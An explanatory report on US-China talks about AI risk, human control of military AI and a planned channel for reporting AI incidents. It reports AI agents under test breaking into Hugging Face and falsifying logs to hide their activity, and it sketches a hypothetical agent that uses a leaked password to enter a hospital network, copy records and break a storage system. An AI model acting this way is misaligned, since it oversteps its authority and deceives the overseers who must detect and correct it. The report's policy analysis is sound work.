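# Talks between major governments on AI risk, human control and crisis communication

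## Why rival governments talk about AI risk

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) have also held official talks about its dangers since 2023. The United States and China matter most in these talks because their companies build most of the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The talks mainly cover how people can keep such systems under control and how one government can warn another when an AI system causes serious harm. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for such warnings. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were still setting up the channel, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

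Neither the United States nor China is offering to slow AI development. Before the September summit, President Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and a Chinese government spokesperson dismissed an American executive's call to pace development as unfair to China, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). Analysts who spoke to the US-funded broadcaster VOA did not expect the two powers to discuss technological cooperation or a general scheme for governing AI, but thought a mechanism for reporting incidents was possible. The governments therefore have a narrow reason to talk, which is that some AI failures harm a country that did not build the system and cannot switch it off.

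### Four dangers that cross borders

An AI agent may act outside its orders. An agent is software that carries out tasks by itself on a user's behalf, by running code or using websites, whereas a chatbot waits for the next prompt (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). The user sets a goal and the agent picks the steps, which may include some the user would have forbidden. An agent can reach a server abroad over the internet as easily as a local one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, named three conditions for losing control of such a system in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a goal that departs from what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found all three in the summer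 of 2026, when agents under test at the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It warned that a local failure could spread across national borders. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

A government harmed by an accident may mistake it for an attack, and the danger depends less on the damage than on what that government believes happened. States already break into each other's networks on purpose, and an intrusion that nobody ordered can leave the same traces as one planned by an intelligence service. AI agents can make the two even harder to tell apart. In the Hugging Face case, VOA noted, agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, which would normally lead an investigator to suspect a person with something to hide.

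Criminals and terrorists can deliberately use AI to do harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says they can run their own agents, at present chiefly for cyberattacks, or hijack other people's agents and exploit whatever those agents have access to. A thief who hijacks an agent inside an AI company might steal the company's models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers biological and chemical risks alongside cyberattacks and other malicious use. Rivals' interests overlap most plainly here, since neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a terrorist group acquires a pathogen. Hijacking complicates matters, though, because the attacking computer may belong to an innocent firm in the other country.

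Armed forces may hand decisions to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He argued that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The danger crosses borders because when one side decides faster, the other thinks it has less time. It is gravest in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. Of the four dangers, this one has the least evidence behind it. Liao said that concrete scenarios of AI errors starting or escalating a war are still lacking, and he called for working them out before anyone pays "a terrible price".

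### A hospital network fails

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US research institute, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would probably want to discuss incidents such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such an attack could make patient records unreadable, forcing nurses to use paper, ambulances to go to other towns and surgeons to postpone operations.

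The cause is in Country B, A's main rival, where a software company has set an agent to improve a program that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need. The agent runs short of data. It finds a working password for the hospitals' network in an old leak, logs in and copies records. To make room for its own files, it changes the settings of a storage system, which then fails. Nobody at the company ordered any of this, and nobody there is watching at that hour.

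Six hours later the two governments stand roughly here:

| Question | Government of Country A | Government of Country B |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Knows that the hospitals are down and which account let the intruder in | Knows nothing, unless the company has noticed and reported it |
| Where did it come from? | Has traced the traffic to servers that a firm in B rents | Could find the firm quickly, once it knows to look |
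| Did a person order it? | Does not know | Does not know until it has asked its own military and intelligence services |
| Is it over? | Cannot tell whether the intruder is in other networks | Depends on the company to find and stop any other running copies |

Country A can wait, retaliate or ask. To ask, it needs a number to call and someone who has the authority to answer. Even then, an honest answer takes time, because the duty officer in B can't deny the attack on the hospitals until B has checked whether one of its own agencies could have been responsible. If B is silent for three hours while it checks, it will look to A as if B is inventing a story.

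When the denial does come, A has little reason to believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. B could change A's mind by giving details that A can check against its own machines, such as the password the agent used, the settings it changed and the minute the company shut it down. These details would also help A's engineers recover the records. But sharing them reveals something about how the company's systems work, and A shows how much it can see when it asks precise questions. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

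All of this assumes that B's government can find out what happened. Triolo thought both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other country. If B has no such rule, the company's lawyers may well advise it to say nothing, and B's ministry will learn of the incident when A makes an accusation.

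Small changes to the scenario would make it much worse without changing what A sees. Criminals in a third country might have hijacked the agent, so the company's denial would be true but the attack would still be deliberate. Or the hospitals might treat naval personnel, and the failure might come during a stand-off at sea, when officers in A are looking for signs that B is preparing to fight.

### The vocabulary of the talks

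An **AI incident** is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, whether by accident, unauthorised action or misuse. This is a working definition, and governments have not agreed on a common one. The OECD argued in *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* that monitoring such events requires a precise and adaptable definition.

An **incident channel** is an agreed line that one government uses to warn another of an AI incident or ask about one. In the hospital case, it would link technical staff on both sides who can read server logs. A **hotline** is a standing direct link between leaders, militaries or agencies for use in any crisis. The two need to connect at some point. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly of any incident that touched nuclear command and control. Incident channels and hotlines can also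 develop separately. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) shows that in September 2026 the Chinese side listed the AI incident channel among the summit's results, separately from a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

Both kinds of link are **confidence-building measures**, steps such as giving notice or exchanging information that lower the risk of misreading without limiting weapons or technology. They suit rivals because no government has to give up an advantage.

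**Human control** is the requirement that people can understand, direct and stop an AI system. Officials use the phrase loosely. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes President Xi Jinping as wanting the development of AI to be "always under human control", which could mean almost anything from a national licensing system to an off switch. Under the UN panel's stricter definition, people have lost control of a system that acts by itself once they can no longer "reliably" steer it, limit it or shut it down. The word "reliably" matters in the hospital case because the company in B could have stopped its agent at any moment if anyone had been looking, so on a loose reading the agent was under human control all night.

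A **readout** is a government's published account of a meeting, and two governments' readouts of the same meeting may differ. According to the US readout of the September summit, which Tulsa Today reprinted in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" and founded a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese list calls the same body the "AI Dialogue" and includes no agreement about the term.

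In US government documents since September 2026, "Super Intelligence" has meant AI in general. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that outdoes people at essentially every mental task, a level that current systems have not reached, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump began to promote the new name in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and a week later he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The order, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in US law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* describes that meaning as a machine-based system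 that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have defined. This would include an email spam filter. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and American promises about "SI" therefore concern AI in general, not specifically machines that surpass humanity. The meaning may change, because Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

A **political commitment** is a public promise that creates no duty under international law, while a **binding commitment** does create one, usually in a treaty. **Unofficial dialogue**, which diplomats often call Track II, brings together experts or former officials who do not speak for their governments. They can test an idea that a serving official could not raise without seeming to concede something, but they cannot commit anyone to it.

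### Who can affect the outcome

Much of the influence of the United States and China in these talks comes from their computing power. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%, according to UN panel figures in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. The panel added that most countries lack the expertise even to assess frontier models. The largest systems are therefore likely to be trained in the United States and China, but agents may run or cause harm elsewhere. A hotline between the two countries would not have helped Australia, for example, which said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

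The gap between the United States and China in AI also affects the talks. At a panel discussion covered by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in either position has reasons to distrust a proposed limit, because the leader fears losing its lead and the pursuer suspects that the limit is meant to keep it behind.

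Russia has a much smaller share of the computing power, but it and the United States together hold the great majority of the world's nuclear warheads. A rule about AI in nuclear command that excluded Russia would not cover one of the two largest arsenals. In September 2026 Trump advocated arms control negotiations among the United States, Russia and China, according to the US account of the summit. The Chinese list contains nothing on the subject.

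The other powers have more specific kinds of influence. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and can set rules for their own forces. Britain also supplies evidence that others use: its government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, as IISD noted in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. France hosted a global AI summit in 2025 and India hosted one in 2026, which gave them a say in the agenda. India is also a nuclear power with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The European Union has no arsenal, and its AI Act does not cover military systems, but its large market gives it influence. Under the Act, companies that offer the most capable models in the EU must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, wherever those companies are based. This creates a link between the company and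 a public authority, which is the link most likely to be missing in the hospital case.

### What talks can produce

A shared statement is the easiest thing for talks to produce. Twenty-two countries declared on 21 September 2026 that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The public knows of that understanding because Bessent described it on television; VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Statements like these would not help Country A at eight in the morning, but they can matter later, because A can hold B to what it said and officials in B can cite the statements when they ask for a reporting law.

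A working channel has named contacts, technical staff, a threshold for calling and some agreement on what the caller will disclose. A good one still works at night and during disputes between the governments. Rivals can agree to a channel because it doesn't restrict anyone's AI, but for the same reason it doesn't prevent the failures it is used to report. Sisson thought that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. That may happen, but two governments could also answer each other's calls for decades without accepting any restrictions on their AI.

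An enforceable limit would restrict what a government or its companies may do. For example, it could deny an AI agent open access to the internet until testers have shown that its operator can stop every copy, or prohibit any AI system from transmitting a nuclear launch order. Each party needs a way to check that the other complies, and there must be a consequence for cheating. Putting the limit in a treaty does not by itself provide either. Without inspections, a government can remain unsure whether its rival is obeying a binding treaty. Even an informal promise might last for years if each government can see that the other is keeping it.

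Of the three products, only a limit could have kept the agent out of the hospitals, but limits also meet the most open resistance. On the day of the 22-country declaration, UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Two days later, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation.

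## The US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

In three years of interrupted talks, the United States and China have agreed on a few sentences about human control and on a plan for an incident channel, but not on any limits. The talks began under President Joe Biden, stopped for two years and started again under President Donald Trump with different officials in charge. That change of officials explains much of what looks confusing in the 2026 record.

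### San Francisco and Geneva

At a meeting near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Fudan University in Shanghai traces the two governments' dialogue on AI to that meeting. The leaders also agreed to restore military contacts, most of which Beijing had cut in 2022 after a senior American politician visited Taiwan, so the AI talks were part of a broader effort to repair relations.

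Six months later, on 14 May 2024, American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva. As far as the public record shows, this is still the only round of talks between the two governments that was only about AI. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation, and the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry sent people to support it.

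The two delegations had different aims. Geopolitechs compares China's approach to its earlier climate talks with Washington, which were partly technical and partly meant to steady the whole relationship. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk and treated AI as a national security issue. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House reported that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing reported that it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and had argued for the UN as the main forum for governing the technology.

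No second round followed, and no official reason is public. One plausible reason is that the two sides had come to Geneva with different aims. The US team wanted to discuss dangerous models and had little to gain from hearing complaints about export controls it had no authority to change. The Chinese side had little reason to share technical detail with a government that was trying to slow China's industry. The timing also made another round harder, since Biden ended his re-election campaign in July 2024 and left office the following January. A general breakdown in relations is a weaker explanation, because the two presidents met again in autumn 2024 and reached an agreement concerning AI.

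### Lima, Busan and the gap

That meeting took place in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, the Geneva talks led to a later agreement, so that one round of talks between officials may have achieved more than its two negative readouts suggested. But Biden had two months left in office, and the leaders did not create a group to work out what their statement required.

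Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term on 30 October 2025 in Busan, South Korea, to stop a trade war. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) records Chinese commitments on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, rare earth exports and retaliation against American chip companies. Beijing's account listed AI among the fields where the two countries might cooperate, along with telecom fraud and infectious disease. No cooperation on AI followed that winter, and when the two governments announced new talks the following May, aisafetychina still described the previous two years as a freeze on direct contact about AI safety.

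### Beijing, May 2026

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented capability for cyberattacks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that it raised high-level concern in both capitals. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments also feared that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse such systems.

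Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. According to Fudan University, the American side argued before the visit that the two countries needed lines of communication to avoid accidental conflict, and hoped to use the summit to launch a formal mechanism. China's Foreign Ministry said only that the two sides were discussing arrangements for the visit.

The two governments presented the results differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May highlighted deals for American workers, farmers and industry, along with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, a Chinese spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On the American side, however, Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most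 important achievements of the visit, alongside trade and investment, according to aisafetychina.

He did not explain what the protocols would contain. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists whom Stanford University's DigiChina project consulted thought the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. By July the governments had still released few details. That month, former American officials argued frankly for talking. Jeannette Chu, who had handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that dialogue helps Washington learn where Chinese AI is going and where it fails, and that a country which cuts itself off can't understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument to put to a sceptical Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to say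 as little as possible in the talks.

Chinese state media and commentators were also suspicious of American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), they claimed that Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared it was losing the race, and they pointed to AI partnerships that China had just signed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda in Washington that September. Only the first is a danger to both countries, since the second is an American complaint against China.

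### The New York consultations of 20 September

In early September, Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing to discuss AI safety in the middle of the month, with Bessent leading the US side. Another Chinese spokesperson, Mao Ning, was asked to confirm the report on 7 September and replied that the two sides were in touch about AI, according to 华侨网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026).

The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily carried the state news agency Xinhua's report as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The report was about trade except for a single sentence on AI at the end.

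Four days later, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry gave the AI discussion more weight, saying that He and Bessent, as the two countries' designated leads, had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the mechanism for trade consultations and that follow-up work would stay within it. The same round also covered matching tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

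Calling this the first dialogue leaves out the 2024 talks in Geneva. The phrase makes sense if Beijing regards the 2026 talks as a new body with its own count of meetings, and the new body does differ from the old one. Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks, while the 2026 talks are run by a treasury secretary and a vice-premier, who spend most of their time together on tariffs. These two have far more authority than the Geneva delegations had, and they can settle in an afternoon what a department head would have to send home for approval. But AI is now negotiated alongside trade issues such as soybeans, and a collapse in the trade talks could end the AI talks too.

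In New York, Bessent concentrated on creating a channel, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The US side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's aims became clearer only after the Washington summit, through a state-media account that said the negotiators had run short of time.

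### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. When he met Trump on the 24th, he proposed that the two sides continue their AI dialogue and together guard against misuse of the technology. The White House released its fact sheet late on the 25th, and the Chinese government published its list of results on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, quotes the AI clauses of both documents. The clauses are similar enough to suggest that officials agreed on a common draft, which each side then edited.

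| Clause | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
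| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | No such agreement |

The difference in names is harmless as long as both terms mean AI in general, but a new American definition could change that. An "SI incident" might then be narrower than an "AI incident", and officials at either end of the line could disagree about whether an event should be discussed on it.

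The difference over the dialogue's status matters a little more. Under the American wording, the dialogue already existed on 25 September. The Chinese wording could also describe a body that the two governments had still to set up. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the New York talks were the previous one. Yet when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would hold its first meeting, and whether senior officials would attend, Mao Ning did not correct the premise that it had not yet met. She told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department, without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

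An exchange in October would have met the date in the American wording but not the one in the Chinese wording, and an exchange in December would meet neither.

On the channel the two texts agree almost word for word, and they leave the same things out:

- **Operator.** Neither government names an office, a person or even a ministry that will send or receive a warning. Bessent and He lead the talks, but they will hardly be the ones who answer at night.
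- **Trigger.** Neither text defines an incident. An investor, Stephen Wu, asked whether it would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The American proposal in New York had at least pointed to a threshold, national security, but no threshold appears in the published clauses.
- **Content of a warning.** Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. A warning could be a bare statement that something has gone wrong, or it could include the technical details that Country A needed in the hospital case.
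- **Starting date.** November is the date for the next exchange of views. The channel has none.

Summit texts are short, and leaders commonly leave such matters to their officials, so the omissions alone don't show bad faith or even disagreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit. Analysts in the article saw the summit's value in the working groups it had created, which might stop disputes from growing. By that measure, AI was behind trade after the Washington summit, because trade already had a functioning board.

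Both governments quickly indicated that the dialogue they had agreed to would not make rules for the whole world, though for different reasons. Washington opposes any global rule-making body, while Beijing wants that work done mainly through the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a post that Stan quotes that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether talks between the two powers would be a sufficient framework for the world. He answered that China wanted the UN as the main channel and described the dialogue with Washington as one useful path among others, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

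### What each side wanted from November

The fullest description of Chinese aims comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account belonging to China's state broadcaster. A person on the Chinese side of the negotiations told it that time had been very tight in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* set out what those problems might be.

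The two sides would need a common way to classify and grade risks. They would have to decide which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control, because without shared definitions there would be little to coordinate. They would also need a notification procedure that sets out which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. According to the account, the mechanism could not remain a verbal promise, and other countries should have a voice in the discussion.

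The source was anonymous, and an outlet of this kind can publish a position that the government may later disown, so the list is best read as an opening position. It is still surprisingly demanding, because a duty to report within a fixed time, with some penalty for silence, goes well beyond setting up a phone line. The duty would also bind China, whose companies and ministries would have to produce the information on time.

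Bessent described the American view of the new dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He repeated that they had agreed to create a direct line for serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

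Both lists include the alert system, but they otherwise differ. Bessent put model testing near the top, while Yuyuan Tantian did not include it among its three directions. China apparently wants a grading scale, which does not appear in the reported parts of Bessent's speech. These differences can perhaps be resolved, because engineers who compare how they test for dangerous behaviour will soon argue about which results are serious, and that would be a start on a common scale.

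Nothing in either list suggested a limit on AI itself. Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, told the news agency AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan thought Trump had more room to approve talks because he was confident in America's lead. If Chan is right, a strong Chinese model could leave Trump with less room to approve talks at roughly the time they would be most useful.

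### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit China hosted in Shenzhen. They also held a three-way meeting that day with Russian President Vladimir Putin. The mood was warm, although Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese access to AI chips three days earlier. In his opening remarks, Trump spoke of oil shipments, Iran, the trade balance and American farmers. Xi spoke of managing differences, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

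In its readout, China called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. The readout did not mention the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described on television. The two sides did agree to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the plan will include a section on AI.

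The meeting produced no visible progress on the channel. The Straits Times wrote afterwards that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a mechanism for notifying each other, and that its scope and operation remained unclear. Agreeing to explore a mechanism is a weaker commitment than the governments made in September, when they agreed to establish a channel. The weaker wording may only reflect a reporter's caution, since neither government has published anything that withdraws the September clause.

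To explain the slow pace, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the newspaper that both sides may want to begin with something easier than AI, such as farm trade. Later events were consistent with his explanation.

### Did the November exchange take place?

No public report up to 4 December shows that it did. The evidence is thin, however, and some of it points the other way.

Press reports after the Shenzhen summit in November continued to treat the promised exchange as separate and still to come. One could argue that the summit was itself the exchange, since the presidents talked about AI there and Bessent had said in advance that their meeting would advance the dialogue. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published Gilad Abiri's essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which suggested that the dialogue should next discuss the duties of developers before they release a system.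 The essay's photo caption still listed the next round as set for November.

Only one source, the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives a specific day for the meeting. Its article *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published around 21 November, said that the two sides had formally confirmed a meeting on 27 November and that preparations were going ahead within the trade mechanism. The article warrants caution. It names nobody who confirmed the date, and the only official it cites is Bessent, who had said on 10 November that preparations had begun. It also says the two governments promised a next round by the end of the year, although both had written November. In addition, 27 November was the day after Thanksgiving, an awkward time to assemble an American delegation.

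If officials did meet that day, they did so very quietly. Other recent talks between the two countries were reported promptly. Their agricultural trade group, created under the new Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November, held talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. The Chinese Commerce Ministry described those talks publicly the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Xinhua reported the New York consultations in September just as promptly. A week without any report of an AI meeting is therefore some evidence that it did not take place, although governments sometimes keep technical meetings private, and a postponement of a few weeks would not be unusual.

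The dialogue has had one confirmed exchange, in New York, and the second has no confirmed date. Officials who need to know more can ask the US Treasury or He Lifeng's office directly.

### Does the channel work yet?

Nothing public shows that it does. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent mentioned only an agreement to establish it. Neither government has announced an operator, a test or a first message.

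The armed forces have separate lines of contact, and progress there is not progress on AI. A working group on crisis communication and prevention held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. Naval and air officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. According to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), the military memorandum on preventing accidents that Beijing announced in September was still unfinished in November, and differing views inside the US administration had slowed it.

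These groups could one day pass on a warning about an AI system on a warship. But no published account gives them responsibility for AI incidents, and the September texts do not connect them to the new channel. If an AI agent from one country had damaged a hospital network in the other on 4 December, officials would have had to use existing contacts, such as an embassy, a military line or a call between Bessent and He.

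The memorandum also gives reason to expect slow progress in the AI talks. The two militaries had an existing working group, a narrow subject and decades of experience with near-collisions, and they still had not finished a text two months after the summit. The AI negotiators began in September with none of these advantages.

### Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. No published agenda includes the AI dialogue or the channel. Stan reports that the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, but the two presidents could still discuss it with each other.

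Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, gave the closest thing to a preview when he spoke at a research institute there on 3 December. He hoped that the fourth meeting would close the year well, and he called for 2027 to be a "year of implementation". His proposals for practical cooperation between the two countries included wider tariff cuts, more direct flights and closer coordination on global problems such as nuclear proliferation and AI safety, according to UDN's *美國會就職前 陸駐美公使：將與兩黨議員接觸*. AI safety was a small part of the list, and he did not announce a meeting.

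Before the summit, the sceptical case is slightly stronger. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build institutions that reduce the need for presidents to step in. So far, every advance on AI in this record has come at or just before a meeting of the two presidents, and the only group of officials dedicated to AI met once. A named operator on each side, or even a date for the missing exchange, would be a modest result from Miami but a real change.

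There may be little time for it. Members of Congress are trying to add tighter controls on AI chips to a defence bill this month, according to Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*. The trade truce that keeps Bessent and He talking expires on 10 January 2027.

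## What major governments have said about human control

Most public promises about human control of AI are only a sentence or two long, so a reader has to work out their meaning from very few words. Four questions help:

1. Which decisions does the statement cover?
2. How much must people be involved in those decisions?
3. Whom does it bind?
4. In what form did the government make it?

Government statements on human control often cover fewer decisions than their headlines suggest. "Military decisions" could include whom to bomb, when to refuel a ship and which satellite photograph an analyst should open first. Officials seldom mean all of these, so it helps to look for qualifiers that narrow the term, such as "major", "critical" or "nuclear".

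Specialists distinguish a person "in the loop", who must approve before the machine acts, from a person "on the loop", who watches and can stop it. Even a person who must approve can do so with little scrutiny. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), CNN reported in September 2026 that US forces patrolling the high seas had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Just before they moved, an officer looked more closely and found that an analyst's chatbot had got the cargo wrong. If nobody had looked, a person would still have given the order to board, which would have satisfied a rule requiring only a human decision.

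Whom a statement binds depends on its wording. "Humans should remain in control" doesn't specify who must act, while a promise about a country's armed forces binds those forces but not its software companies. A statement's form affects how easily a government can back out of it. A statute holds until the legislature changes it, whereas a president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum with a signature. Abandoning a published readout causes some embarrassment. A remark on television is the easiest to abandon, because the government can say the speaker was simplifying.

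### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi did not sign a text in Lima. Each government published its own readout, and the two match closely on AI. According to the Chinese readout, as reported by CCTV News, the presidents affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that military AI should be developed in a prudent and responsible way. The White House readout included both points.

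The nuclear part of the Lima text covers only the decision to use the weapons. Software could still sort the radar data, judge whether an attack was real, rank the possible responses and transmit the order without contradicting the text. The Biden administration had unilaterally promised more in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed to keeping a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. That wording covers both the early-warning system and the transmission of orders. The Lima sentence includes neither "informing" nor "executing", perhaps because a shorter text let both sides avoid discussing how their own command systems work.

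"Control" is a fairly strong word for the human role, since it means more than watching a machine. But the Lima text sets no minimum for the time or information a leader must have, so a president with four minutes and a single recommended option would still count as being in control.

The part about prudence covers all military AI and requires no specific action. China had already used similar language in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which asked countries, especially the major ones, to take a prudent and responsible attitude to AI in the military field. Xi therefore made no new concession by repeating it. The nuclear sentence was the important new part, because it remains China's clearest public commitment on the subject.

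The statement is a political commitment between two governments and has no legal force, so Biden's successor could have dropped it without breaking any law. Russia was not a party. The presidents affirmed a need, which is weaker than promising what their forces will or will not do. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* noted that little further cooperation followed. Still, both governments published nearly the same sentence in their own names, so neither can claim that the other made it up.

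### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Shenzhen understanding is much harder to pin down. Bessent described it on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the presidents met, and his exact words are in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave three versions in one interview:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
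- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- The two governments accept that "no major military operation should be launched" unless a person takes part.

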